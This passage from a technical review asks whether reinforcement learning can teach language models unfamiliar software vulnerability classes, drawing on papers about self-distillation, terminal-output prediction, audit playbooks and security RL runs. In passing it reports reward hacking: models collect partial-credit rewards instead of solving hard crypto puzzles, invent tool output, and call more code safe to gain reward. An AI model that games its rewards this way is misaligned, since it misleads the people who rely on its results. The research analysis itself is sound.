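In this example, ordinary RL taught the model to use the notes, and only the other method stored much of their content.

The test programs have to be new to the model, and the researchers have to remove the explanation from the entire harness, since a code comment or a tool's help text may repeat it. They also need a comparison model that practiced the same amount on the same tasks but never saw the notes. If that model also reached 45%, the notes would not explain the gain. Before training, they should measure pass@k without the notes to check that the gain is not just sharpening.

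### Learning from feedback on failed attempts

Hübotter and colleagues built a training method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), that uses feedback specific to each attempt, such as a runtime error or a failed test. The model first attempts a task as usual. The algorithm then gives the same model a prompt that includes the feedback. If another attempt in the group succeeded, the prompt includes that solution too.

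In this second role, the model acts as a teacher but writes no new answer. The algorithm records how probable each token of the original attempt is now that the feedback is visible, along with the likeliest alternatives. It then trains the model without the feedback to match those probabilities. Each token gets its own advantage:

log [ π(token | task, feedback, earlier tokens) / π(token | task, earlier tokens) ].

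In one example, the task is to return all numbers up to n, and the feedback is that n should not be included. The teacher's probabilities differ from the original ones mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range, so training changes those tokens and leaves the rest of the answer nearly unchanged.

Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn even when every attempt in a group earns a reward of 0, because the error messages still change the teacher's probabilities.

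Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. The model had no feedback during the test, so the gain came from changes to its weights. Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers, the simplest way to generate with feedback and train without it, reached 42.7%.

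They also applied SDPO to single problems that the model almost never solved. On nine problems with a pass@64 below 3%, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept earlier feedback in the context. On one problem, SDPO found a solution after 321 attempts, while the other two methods found none. The researchers kept only problems that at least one method had solved, so the percentages don't measure how often SDPO succeeds on hard problems in general. But the result shows that a model can make progress on a task before its first success.

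Whether the model learned any new primitives is less clear. The teacher is the same model with more text in its prompt, so it can only use feedback it already understands. For example, it can use an error message about division by zero if it knows what division by zero is. Much of the benefit also came from the model's own correct solutions. In a comparison of feedback types, training reached 39.9% with program output alone, 42.6% with the model's own correct solutions alone and 48.3% with both. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO, and Hübotter and colleagues conclude that the method depends on how well a model learns from its context.

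Ordinary program output may not be enough to teach a model about missing authorization checks. The bulletin board returns another member's message without any error, and nothing in that output indicates a flaw to a model that lacks the concept of an object reference. Feedback such as "this message belongs to a different user" would help much more, because the harness designer would have supplied the missing concept.

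*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) also trains a model to do on its first attempt what it could previously do only after a critique. The paper says this "compiles away" the need for feedback. But *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) argues that existing methods of this kind do not guarantee steady improvement in reward. Because they adjust one token at a time, they can also miss the delayed consequences of early decisions. For example, a security agent might choose the wrong part of a program to inspect and get uninformative output for the rest of the rollout, though no single later token would be the mistake.

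### Learning to predict what the environment returns

Shrivastava and colleagues take a more direct approach to the text that GRPO leaves out of the loss. Their method, ECHO, trains the agent to predict the terminal output that follows each of its commands:

total loss = GRPO loss on the agent's tokens + 0.05 × prediction loss on the terminal's tokens.

If the agent displays the developer notes with a terminal command, the words of the notes become training targets. This is the same next-token training that can add facts during mid-training, applied to text the agent happens to encounter. Failed rollouts also provide training targets, which matters because often fewer than 15% of the 8-billion-parameter model's rollouts succeeded. The weight is only 0.05 because at 0.2, some runs collapsed into behaviour that produced predictable but useless output.

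The researchers trained three starting models on 8,770 terminal tasks, then tested them on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench-2.0.

| Starting model | Before RL, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@1 | ECHO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@5 | ECHO, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57% | 2.70% | 5.17% | 8.99% | 13.48% |
| Qwen3-8B after expert demonstrations | 5.62% | 7.64% | 7.87% | 17.98% | 17.98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.27% | 5.17% | 10.79% | 13.48% | 19.10% |

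The model that had already learned from demonstrations gained almost nothing on this benchmark. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that demonstrations and ECHO both teach a model how terminals behave, but demonstrations also teach strategy, such as what to try first and when to stop.

They also measured how well each model predicted terminal output in transcripts from a different, stronger model. ECHO lowered Qwen3-8B's average prediction loss from 0.29 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training, and from 0.46 to 0.32 and from 0.35 to 0.25 on two less familiar sets. GRPO alone made the agent more successful but barely changed its prediction loss. This supports the analysis of the episode with the note, because training only on the agent's actions hardly affected how well it predicted the environment's text.

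Prediction loss could fall because the model learned how directory listings and test reports usually look, so a lower loss does not show that it stored a particular fact. A stronger test would be to put a new fact in the training containers, then ask the model about it in a container where the fact does not appear.

Predicting terminal output sometimes improves an agent without any reward. Shrivastava and colleagues took a model already trained with ECHO, switched off the GRPO loss, and trained it for up to 100 more steps on terminal output alone. At the best checkpoint, success rose by 10 percentage points on a set of Python tasks and by 5.2 points on general terminal tasks, but fell by 3.9 points on a third set. They suspect the Python tasks worked well because their error messages and printed values show what the agent should change. Missing authorization checks are more like the third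 set. The agent could learn to predict perfectly that the bulletin board will return message 12 without learning that this user should not be able to read it.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, combine prediction with self-distillation. Their agent learns to predict the environment's responses, taught by a version of the model that has already seen them. Training uses no task rewards. On a customer-service benchmark, Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 6.4 percentage points higher than with SDPO and 4.1 higher than with GRPO. On AppWorld, where agents complete tasks by writing code that operates several apps, it scored 10.71 points higher than with SDPO and 3.57 higher than with GRPO.

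These differences imply that SDPO did worse than GRPO on both benchmarks, by 2.3 and about 7.1 points. Its advantage on contest problems therefore did not carry over to tasks with many steps, where one would expect the problem of delayed consequences to matter most.

These scores all measure whether agents complete tasks, not whether they remember a specific fact from the feedback. Guo and colleagues also describe a method by Shenfeld and colleagues that applies self-distillation to demonstrations to teach new knowledge and skills. That is closer to storing a specific fact, but the knowledge comes from the demonstrations, as it came from the teacher's solutions in the work by Cai and colleagues.

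### Keeping the lessons outside the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and save what it learns as text. *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoHunt, which does this with a "playbook" of written instructions for examining software. The playbook starts empty. One agent uses it to examine a program, an evaluator compares the agent's findings with a published security advisory that the agent has not seen, and a third agent revises the playbook to address what went wrong. EvoHunt keeps a revision only if it scores at least as well as a competing version on the same programs.

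The researchers developed the playbooks using 813 advisories from 2023 to 2025 and tested them on 371 from January to April 2026. GPT-5.4 produced a playbook of 1,616 lines, and GLM-5.1 produced one of 2,177. The researchers then gave both playbooks to two smaller Qwen models, with short additions to suit each model. The table shows how many of the 371 target flaws each model found.

| Model | Empty playbook | GPT-5.4's playbook | GLM-5.1's playbook |
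|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 23 | not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | 36 | not tested | 42 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 9 | 19 | 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 7 | 17 |

The empty-playbook column shows how each model would perform if its playbook were removed. No model's weights changed, so each would return to its starting level.

The playbooks mostly taught how to judge findings. The share of GPT-5.4's findings that the evaluator accepted as serious vulnerabilities rose from 10.7% to 27.1%. Reviewers also checked samples of its accepted findings that did not match the target flaw. The share of false alarms in these samples fell from 29.4% to zero, although the second sample contained only 25 findings. GLM-5.1's false alarms did not fall, and it found only six more target flaws, a gain so small that another run might not repeat it. Wang and colleagues developed each playbook only once and relied on a language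 model as the main judge.

The evaluator also provided much more information than a reward. It had access to the advisory, and its explanation of each failure guided the next revision, so knowledge could pass from the advisory into the playbook. This makes EvoHunt a plausible way to supply knowledge of a class that a model barely saw in pretraining. But the experiment did not test that, because the researchers split the advisories by date, not by class. Path traversal, for example, made up about a tenth of both sets, and the models may already have known it well.

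Mastermind instead divides the work among three components. Du and colleagues trained a planner, a Qwen model, to write a short strategy for each task. A separate executor with fixed weights carries out the strategy. The third component keeps a written record of what earlier attempts at the same task revealed, such as relevant files and failed ideas. These facts are rarely useful for any other task, so Du and colleagues keep them out of the weights.

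The planner was trained on 260 CyberGym tasks, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO, and the system was tested on 200 others. Ablations removed each part of the system in turn, using GPT-5.4 mini as the executor and allowing up to eight attempts per task.

| | No trained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|
| No record of earlier attempts | 42.5% | 45.5% |
| Record of earlier attempts | 53.0% | 60.0% |

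The trained planner added seven percentage points with the record but only three without it, a gain of six tasks that could be chance. The complete system reached 45% with an untrained planner, and training raised that by 15 points. The planner seems to have learned mostly how to turn a record of failures into a better plan. One would expect this from training with notes in the context, and its fine-tuning examples did contain such records.

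Some of what the planner learned also helped models it had not trained with. It had trained only with GPT-5.4 mini, but replacing the untrained planner with the trained one raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 72.5% to 84.5% and GLM 5.1's from 58.5% to 71%. These gains come from fine-tuning and GRPO together, so they do not show how much GRPO contributed. They also do not show that the planner learned a new vulnerability class, because the researchers did not hold any class out of training.

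### How a grader can starve a rare class

Even when the environment contains the missing knowledge, the grader can discourage an agent from using it. Brumley points out that real programs often contain several flaws. If every crash earns the same reward, an agent can keep finding the easiest flaw and never learn to look for the others.

Suppose a program has one easy flaw that the agent finds in 30% of rollouts and one from a rare class that it finds in 1%, and each rollout reports at most one flaw. If training makes every successful solution more probable by the same factor, as in Wu and colleagues' idealised description, the agent will eventually report the easy flaw about 97% of the time and the rare one about 3%. By then almost every rollout succeeds, so GRPO gets almost no further training signal. In a real run, the rare flaw's share could end up even lower, because at the start about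 85% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain no example of it and would reinforce only the easy flaw.

A grader that looks only for crashes can discourage a model from finding other kinds of flaws. Suppose five of 16 rollouts crash the program, and another correctly finds that the program shows private messages to the wrong users. The grader gives that finding a reward of 0, which becomes an advantage of about −0.67, so training makes that investigation less likely.

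The problem also affects measured success rates. Given eight independent attempts at each of Du and colleagues' 200 test tasks, GPT-5.5 reproduced the intended flaw in 126. In another 20, its best result was a crash other than the intended one. If the grader had accepted any crash, the success rate would have been 73% instead of 63%. CyberGym avoids this by requiring an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one.

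Partial credit can bring the problem back during training. Mastermind's planner earned about 2.20 points for a wrong crash and 2.57 for the right one, before small adjustments. The two outcomes therefore receive similar advantages in a group where most attempts achieve little.

Rewarding only one intended flaw creates a different problem, because the agent gets no reward if it finds a real flaw that the designer didn't know about. Wang and colleagues counted such findings as misses, including one that matched an advisory published after they had collected their data. Careful preparation does not prevent this. Brumley reports that half of the hand-made programs in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automated security systems, contained flaws that the organisers had not intended.

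Brumley's response is an audit task, which asks the agent to find all the vulnerabilities in a program. The agent does not know how many there are, or whether there are any. It can submit several demonstrations. The grader runs each one and groups those that expose the same flaw. If a demonstration reveals a flaw that the designer didn't know about, the grader adds that flaw to the list of correct answers.

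The score combines recall, the share of known flaws that the agent found, with precision, the share of its submissions that are valid. Brumley says the two are multiplied but does not give a complete formula. If the score is simply their product, an agent that finds one of four flaws and submits nothing else scores 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. Finding a second flaw raises the score to 0.5, but submitting the first one again does not raise it. If the agent finds two flaws but also makes two false claims, the score is 0.25.

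Rollouts that find more flaws score higher, so scores can still differ after the agent has mastered the easy flaw. A rare class can then contribute to learning as soon as any rollout finds an example. Brumley does not report results from training an agent on this task, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The audit task gives credit for each distinct flaw, regardless of its class, so in a program with 20 memory errors and one missing authorization check, finding the missing check raises recall by less than 5 percentage points. Brumley's grader also groups findings by the sequence of function calls that led to a crash. A missing authorization check does not cause a crash, so the designer would need another way to confirm and count findings of that class. If neither the designer nor any rollout has found a flaw, it is not on the list, and the agent is not penalized for missing it.

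## What training runs on security tasks show

Most experiments that isolate the effect of RL use mathematics, puzzles or small programs. Training runs on security tasks are more relevant to the question but harder to interpret, because many combine RL with demonstrations and most start from models with undisclosed pretraining data.

To test directly whether reinforcement learning can teach a barely known vulnerability class, researchers would have to reward a model for finding a class that its pretraining had barely covered. Most "unseen" test sets contain new examples of classes the model has practised. A stricter test keeps a whole class out of the training tasks, but the base model may still have read about that class in pretraining. Such a test shows whether skill transfers from practised classes to an unpractised one, not whether practice can teach an unknown one.

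Two well-documented runs trained agents that act in a sandbox. Normann, Happe and colleagues trained a model to gain administrator access to Linux machines (*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, 2026), and Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács trained one on cryptography puzzles (*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, 2025). Simoni, Fontana and colleagues (*Improving LLM Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2025) and Nie, Li and colleagues (*VulnLLM-R*, 2025) trained models to read code and decide whether it is vulnerable. The security company depthfirst describes a fifth run in *Training State of the Art Vulnerability Discovery Agents through Reinforcement Learning*.

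| Run | Base model | Training | New in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normann and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Demonstrations, then RL | All specific details, and one whole family of flaws |
| Muzsai and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | RL | Individual puzzles |
| Simoni and colleagues | Three models, 3 to 8 billion | RL, with supervised training as a separate comparison | Individual functions and two other datasets |
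| Nie and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Demonstrations; RL afterwards made results worse | 6 CWE entries in Python and 14 in C and C++ |
| depthfirst | gpt-oss-120b | RL | Different programs and, in an internal test, different kinds of flaw |

### An agent that never practised one family

In Linux privilege escalation, someone with an ordinary account gains the powers of the administrator, called root, usually because of a configuration mistake. Normann and colleagues chose this task because a program can check the result. The grader puts a new random secret in a file that only root can read, and an attempt succeeds only if the agent obtains root access and retrieves the secret.

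A generator produced training machines containing mistakes from ten families, such as reused passwords and scheduled jobs that ordinary users can edit. A larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, solved many of these machines, and 2,000 of its successful attempts became demonstrations for the small model. The small model then trained with RL on generated machines. The reward was 1 for success and −1 for failure, with a small bonus for quick success and a small penalty for malformed tool calls.

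The test used 12 other machines, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 20 rounds per attempt, where a round is one response from the model and the commands it runs. The original model succeeded in 49 of 120 attempts, or 40.8%. After fine-tuning on the demonstrations it succeeded in 95, or 79.2%, and after RL in 112, or 93.3%. RL added 17 of the 63 extra successes, or 27%. This share depends on the order of the stages. All the RL runs started from the fine-tuned model, and RL on the original model might have produced some of the gains credited to the demonstrations.

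Eleven of the 17 successes came from two machines that the fine-tuned model could already solve about half the time. It had failed the other attempts because it tried too few candidate passwords or did not finish a long procedure within 20 rounds. RL sharpened this existing ability, and the model then solved both machines every time.

The final agent also solved all ten machines from the practised families in every attempt, although training had excluded the passwords, file locations and programs used in the test. For example, it had practised on 24 programs with excessive privileges and could then deal with a different one. It had therefore learned more than a list of specific solutions. But the base model may have known some of the test programs from pretraining, since the researchers removed them only from their own training data.

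The family that Normann and colleagues withheld involves Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers. An account that looks ordinary can have the equivalent of root access to the whole machine if it has permission to control Docker. The fine-tuned model failed all ten attempts at this machine, while the model trained with RL succeeded in two, or three when given 60 rounds.

Ten attempts per model are too few to show whether RL helped here. If RL had made no difference and two of the 20 attempts had succeeded by chance, both successes would have come from the RL model about 24% of the time. With two successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the RL model's success rate is about 6% to 51%. The fine-tuned model's score of zero also doesn't show that it could not have produced the solution, because a model that succeeds in a quarter of attempts would still fail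 ten in a row about 6% of the time.

Normann and colleagues suggest that the base model learned too little about Docker in pretraining, and they cite Zhao and colleagues' finding that RL amplifies behaviour from pretraining. Their main evidence is that Gemma 4 31B solved the same machine in all ten attempts without this training. But Gemma has nearly eight times as many parameters as the base model and comes from a different developer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining data.

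The small model also behaved as if it knew part of the class. In every failed attempt, it noticed that it had access to Docker. It usually became root inside a container but could not use this to take control of the host machine. It then used its remaining rounds to start more containers and try passwords. Password searches had earned rewards in several of the practised families, so training may have strengthened habits that got in the way of the unpractised family.

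Another of their results makes this explanation more plausible. When the reward included a bonus for using fewer rounds, agents often tried familiar methods before finding evidence that they would work. Their success on new machines from the practised families fell from a peak of 90% to 75% by the end of training, although success on the training machines stayed high. With the plain success reward, it fell only from 88% to 83%. An incentive to finish quickly favours familiar classes, which doesn't help when the flaw belongs to another class.

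The researchers also tried a version of the deleted-notes training described earlier. They gave the teacher model the solution to each machine, then removed it from the transcripts before training the small model on them. The small model then solved 65.2% of new generated machines, compared with 73.2% when the teacher had worked without the solution. A teacher given the solution may skip the investigation that the student needs to learn. But each note described only one machine, so we can't tell from this result whether deleting a general explanation of a vulnerability class would work better.

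Finally, training made the agent less dependent on being told how to work, which may explain some of the measured gain. This is useful, but it doesn't require learning anything new about security. In a repeat of the test, the original model's success rate fell from 42.1% with a detailed prompt to 21.7% with a minimal one, while the final model's rate stayed between 88.3% and 91.7% across three prompts.

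### Learning to wait for the result

Muzsai and colleagues applied RL with verifiable rewards to an interactive security task in 2025, before Normann and colleagues, who say they knew of no earlier example. Muzsai and colleagues used a simpler task. Their environment, Random-Crypto, generates "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player must recover hidden text called a flag. The puzzles cover 50 types of weak or misused cryptography. The keys and flags are random, so a model cannot succeed by remembering an answer.

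Muzsai and colleagues ran GRPO directly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without demonstrations, so the whole gain over that model comes from RL. They trained on 5,000 generated puzzles and tested on 50 others that they had checked by hand. The model could run Python code up to four times per puzzle. Each of the 250 training steps used four puzzles with eight attempts at each, for about 8,000 rollouts in total.

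Training used only easy puzzles, because early experiments with harder ones went badly. The correct flag earned 1, but the model could also earn 0.1 for a properly formatted answer, 0.2 for a valid tool call and 0.5 for code that ran without errors. If these rewards are added together, a failed attempt could earn 0.8. On hard puzzles, where correct flags were rare, the models learned to collect the smaller rewards instead of working on the puzzle. The partial credit gave the models a training signal, but it was unrelated to finding the solution.

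On easy puzzles, pass@8 reached 88% after training without hints. How much it improved is unclear because the paper gives two starting scores, 35% in the introduction and 10% in the tables. The 10% score appears to come from a test that also included harder puzzles. A pass@8 of 10% would mean that the original model succeeded in at most 6% of individual attempts, but it succeeded in about 10% at the start of training on easy puzzles. If 35% is the right starting score, RL added 53 percentage points rather than 78.

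Early in the training records, the model often wrote suitable code but made up the output instead of waiting for the code to run. The share of attempts with code that ran successfully rose from 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps, and correct formatting rose from 40% to nearly 80% in the first 50. The rate of correct solutions rose more gradually, from 10% to 30%. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from learning to use the tool properly, with the model already having the cryptographic knowledge.

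Muzsai and colleagues also tested the model on other tasks, including picoCTF, a collection of 120 puzzles from several areas of security. The best versions, which had received hints during some or all of their training, raised pass@8 to 18%, from 7% or 10% (the paper again gives two figures). The version trained without hints improved by only one percentage point. Since 95 of the puzzles came with files that the agent could not process efficiently, this benchmark mostly tests whether the agent can recognise a problem that a short program will solve.

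On 135 multiple-choice cryptography questions, one version rose from about 4% to 19% at pass@8, and the others did not improve. Even 19% is far below chance. If each question has one right answer among eight options, eight random guesses have a 66% chance of including it. The models must have been failing for reasons other than ignorance, such as not giving a usable answer, so the gain is poor evidence of new cryptographic knowledge.

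Muzsai and colleagues conclude that RL gave the agent "robust internal routines for reasoning and tool interaction." Their results support this for tool interaction. The results cannot show whether RL taught the agent an unfamiliar vulnerability class, because the training and test puzzles came from the same 50 types, and many of these, such as the Caesar cipher, are standard textbook material.

### Judging whether code is vulnerable

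Simoni and colleagues trained small general-purpose models to detect whether a function was vulnerable. They trained on 80% of DiverseVul, a dataset with nearly 19,000 vulnerable functions from 150 CWE entries, and tested on the rest and on two other datasets. They started GRPO from the general models, with a reward that covered the verdict, the format and the explanation.

Half of the test functions were vulnerable, so random guessing would score 50%. On DiverseVul, the accuracy of Simoni and colleagues' Qwen model rose from 52% with the better of two prompts to 67% after training. It rose from 59% to 64% on BigVul and stayed at 57% on CleanVul. The two Llama models also appear to have improved, but several of their reported accuracies do not match the reported detection rates for vulnerable and safe functions, so the size of their gains is uncertain.

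Supervised fine-tuning on the same data left the Qwen model at 50%, because the model called almost every function vulnerable. This comparison favours RL because the RL models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while the fine-tuned models learned to give only the verdict. Either the training method or the written reasoning could explain the result. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 62% on DiverseVul with both methods.

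The main obstacle described by the sharpening view hardly applies to a task with two possible answers. Each group contained 12 attempts, and if a model guesses at random, the chance that all 12 are wrong is one in 4,096. The model therefore receives plenty of rewards even if it understands nothing about the task. It could in principle use them to learn which features distinguish vulnerable code, much as an ordinary classifier does, but it could equally learn an irrelevant pattern in the dataset or settle on one answer. When the reward weights were fixed, two of the models learned to call every function vulnerable. Simoni and colleagues avoided this by shifting weight from format to correctness during training.

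Simoni and colleagues also compared the models' explanations with MITRE's definitions of the weaknesses in the code. For out-of-bounds writes, in which a program writes outside the memory set aside for some data, the Qwen model's average similarity score rose from 41 to 48 out of 100. Nobody had told the models which CWE entry each function belonged to, so the researchers attribute the gains to "better use of prior knowledge." This agrees with the sharpening view, but the smaller Llama model showed no such change for the same weakness. Similarity to a definition is also a crude measure, since an explanation can use the right vocabulary and still be wrong about the code.

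They withheld no CWE entry from training. CleanVul did include programming languages that the training data lacked, but a familiar weakness written in Java still belongs to the same class. Several other RL studies have a similar limitation because they test on new CVEs (public records of individual vulnerabilities in particular products), not on new classes. *VULPO* (2025) reports good results on 31 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code from unseen CVEs. *R2Vul* (2025) reports that every method it compared found a larger share of the vulnerabilities in unseen CVEs than in familiar ones, but the unseen set may simply have been easier.

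*VULPO* also reports results by class. All the models it tested did fairly well on classic flaws, such as copying data into a buffer without checking its size, but poorly on improper access control, the broad category that includes missing authorization checks. This category is extremely common, so a lack of pretraining examples probably does not explain the low scores. The models may instead have lacked information about who was supposed to have access, which code samples often omit. A low score for one class is therefore not enough to show that pretraining omitted it.

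### Whole CWE entries held out

Nie and colleagues come closer to testing unfamiliar classes, but they used supervised training. To train a small model to reason about code, they collected reasoning transcripts from two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and kept only those that reached the right verdict. When both larger models repeatedly failed, the researchers wrote general guidance on that type of weakness and let the models try again. They wrote 73 pieces of guidance for 19 CWE entries, so some of the knowledge in the transcripts came from people, even though the researchers deleted the guidance from the prompts before training.

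The training data covered 18 CWE entries in Python and 31 in C and C++. The test sets added 6 more in Python and 14 more in C and C++. The table shows F1 scores for three versions of the model on the whole test set and on the held-out entries alone.

| Version | Python, all entries | Python, held out | C, all entries | C, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final model, with filtered reasoning | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 |
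| Verdicts without reasoning | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 |
| Unfiltered reasoning from the teachers | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 |

The version trained on verdicts alone did better than the final model overall but much worse on held-out entries, especially in Python. Training on correct reasoning seems to have taught the model a method it could apply to weaknesses it had not practised. Nie and colleagues argue that this ability came from their training, because the original model did poorly.

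The original model's poor score is weak evidence that it lacked the knowledge, because it could have known the relevant concepts and failed to apply them in a single attempt, as the untrained models did in other experiments. The test is also small. The Python set has 71 vulnerable samples for 24 entries, so about 18 belong to the six held-out entries if the samples are evenly spread.

A held-out CWE entry may also be closely related to entries in the training data. For example, CWE has separate entries for reading and writing outside a permitted area of memory, and both fall under a broader entry for memory errors. Nie and colleagues merged these entries to avoid ambiguity in a separate test on whole projects. A stronger test would remove an entire branch of the catalogue from the training data, so that no close relative of the held-out class remained.

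After the supervised stage, Nie and colleagues tried GRPO on samples that the teachers could not solve, and the model got worse. The reward was highest for identifying both the presence and type of a vulnerability, and lower for detecting only its presence. After training, the model missed many more vulnerabilities because it called more code safe. Nie and colleagues suspect that this was an easy way to collect rewards, since a "safe" verdict does not require naming a class. They left designing a better reward to future work, so the result is evidence against this one design rather than RL in general.

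*From Evaluation to Optimisation* (2026) got better results with a different reward when training models to name the CWE entry for vulnerable Python code. Its penalty reflects the catalogue's hierarchy, so different wrong answers can receive different rewards. GRPO reduced the total penalty of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model by 27.9% on one dataset, to below that of a version 4.5 times as large. Supervised training with the same penalty did not generalise to data unlike the training set. Such a reward could lead a model from a broad category to a rarer entry within it, if the model can already produce the rarer entry's name.

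Many RL runs for vulnerability detection begin with a supervised stage, as *From SFT to RL* (2026) notes. The final score then reflects both what the model learned from demonstrations and what it learned from rewards. A study can separate the two by reporting the score after each stage, as Normann and colleagues did.

### From smart contracts to other software

The company depthfirst reports transfer between kinds of flaw that are less alike. It trained its agent, dfs-mini1, to audit smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer funds. The training contracts came from past audits, and the reward rose with the share of known flaws the agent found. The company describes no supervised stage, so it credits RL with the whole improvement.

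On EVMBench Detect, a public benchmark of serious smart-contract flaws, depthfirst says that eight attempts by dfs-mini1 together found more flaws than eight attempts by any frontier model it tested, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. Neither the benchmark nor the training reward penalized false alarms enough to discourage them. An agent that finds four of five flaws scores 80% whether it submits four reports or forty. As training went on, dfs-mini1 learned to report many more vulnerabilities per task, and the company acknowledges that the number of false positives grew.

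The more relevant claim from depthfirst is that dfs-mini1 did "considerably" better than the untrained model on Deep Vulnerable Hard, at both pass@1 and pass@3. This internal benchmark is based on past CVEs in various languages. The company says the tools, prompts and programs were all new to dfs-mini1, but it gives no figures for the improvement. It contrasts smart-contract flaws with web flaws such as insecure direct object references, the kind that left the bulletin board's private messages unprotected. It argues that in both settings the agent has to follow untrusted data through a system and notice where a check is missing.

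If the result is real, it fits combination well. The model would have practised a general procedure on smart contracts and applied it to web programs, using facts it had already learned about them. The result would not show that the agent learned the idea of an object reference from smart contracts. The RL run did not include web flaws, but gpt-oss-120b is a large general model whose pretraining data probably covered them extensively and may have included past CVEs.

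The agent may also have scored higher simply because it reported more suspected flaws. That would raise its score on any kind of software if the internal benchmark, like EVMBench, counts only the flaws found. To rule this out, depthfirst would also need to publish the false alarms and compare the two models at the same number of reports. Nobody else has reproduced the result, and depthfirst sells security products based on this work.

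### Frontier models and contaminated tests

Much larger models can succeed where these small ones fail. In the privilege-escalation test, Claude Opus 4.7 solved all 12 machines in every attempt, including the one with the Docker flaw. Normann and colleagues also cite a Mozilla report that security fixes in Firefox rose from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, mostly because of agents built on language models. These results from finished systems do not show whether a particular ability came from pretraining, demonstrations, RL or the harness, because no one compared versions of the same model that differed in only one of these.

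A strong result can also come from memory. Nie and colleagues tested agents on modified versions of real projects, including the web server Nginx. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly identified some flaws that depended on how distant parts of Nginx interact, without seeing the relevant code. The models seemed to know Nginx's design already, which the researchers suggest may be due to data leakage. Such knowledge is useful in real security work, but it makes a test of unfamiliar vulnerability classes misleading.

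Contamination can raise scores in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. A model may remember the solution to a particular task, as in the 71 cases that CTFusion found in security contests. Random-Crypto and the privilege-escalation test prevent this with random keys and secrets, but a model can still remember the general method.

Datasets of vulnerable code can also contain duplicates and systematic quirks. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) argues that models often learn these instead of real vulnerability patterns, so they score well on a dataset's own test set and poorly elsewhere. Nie and colleagues removed any sample that shared a run of 20 tokens with another and replaced function names that gave away the answer. These steps protect the comparison between their training and test sets but do not affect the base model's earlier training.

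Nie and colleagues examined one case in which the dataset labeled code as repaired, although the repair was incomplete and had introduced another recorded vulnerability. An RL grader that relied on this label would penalize a model for noticing the remaining flaw. Such errors affect rare classes more, because a few wrong labels can make up a large share of their examples. Nie and colleagues left out entries with very few examples, which improved the quality of their data but removed the classes most relevant to this question.

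### The missing experiment

None of the five runs varied the amount of pretraining data about a vulnerability class. To do this, researchers would have to control pretraining, as Zhang and colleagues did with arithmetic stories. They could pretrain several copies of a model on corpora that differ only in how much material they contain about one class.

One copy of the model would train on no text about the vulnerability class, a second on its definition but no examples, a third on the definition and a few worked code reviews, and a fourth on the normal amount of text about it. The researchers would replace the removed text with other programming material of similar length, so that all four copies trained on the same number of tokens.

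Missing authorization checks would be a poor choice of vulnerability class, because ideas about permission and ownership appear throughout ordinary text, and removing them would damage much else the model needs. A narrow class tied to one programming framework would be easier to remove. To be certain that one copy had seen nothing about the class, the researchers could invent a framework with its own rules and characteristic flaw, as Yuan and colleagues invented functions, but an invented flaw might be simpler than a real one.

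Before RL, every copy would attempt the same tasks many times, graded in a way that guessing cannot pass, and answer separate questions about each primitive. Ten attempts, as in the Docker test, would be too few. After ten failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, while 300 failures would lower that limit to about 1%.

In each set of runs, all copies would then go through RL with the same tasks, reward and number of rollouts. One set would include tasks on the class under study, to test whether rewarded practice can teach a class that the model barely knows. Another set would use only tasks on other classes, to test transfer, as the Docker machine did, but with known pretraining exposure to the class under study. The training containers would hold no explanation of the class, so that the model could not read there what pretraining had left out.

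Each condition would need about ten runs, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that identical settings can succeed in one run and fail in the next. With four levels of exposure and two sets of tasks, that means 80 RL runs but only four pretrained models. The researchers should also record how many groups contained a success. If the model with no exposure failed and none of its groups contained a success, the zero-advantage argument would explain the failure, but if dozens did, the failure would need another explanation.

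The final test would use new programs, with and without reference documents about the class. The table shows how to interpret the possible results for the copy that had seen nothing about the class before practising it during RL.

| Result after RL | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fails even with the documents | The task is too hard for the model, or RL did not teach it to use such documents |
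| Succeeds only with the documents | The model can apply the knowledge but has not stored it |
| Succeeds without them and answers the separate questions | Practice taught the model the class |
| Succeeds without them but fails the separate questions | The model found a shortcut, or learned a procedure that it cannot describe |

A comparison with the other copies would show how much exposure was enough. If the copy given only a definition did no better than the copy given nothing, while the copy given worked reviews learned quickly, developers would know they need examples of people finding the flaw rather than more descriptions of it. If all four copies ended up equally good, the strong sharpening view would be wrong for this class.

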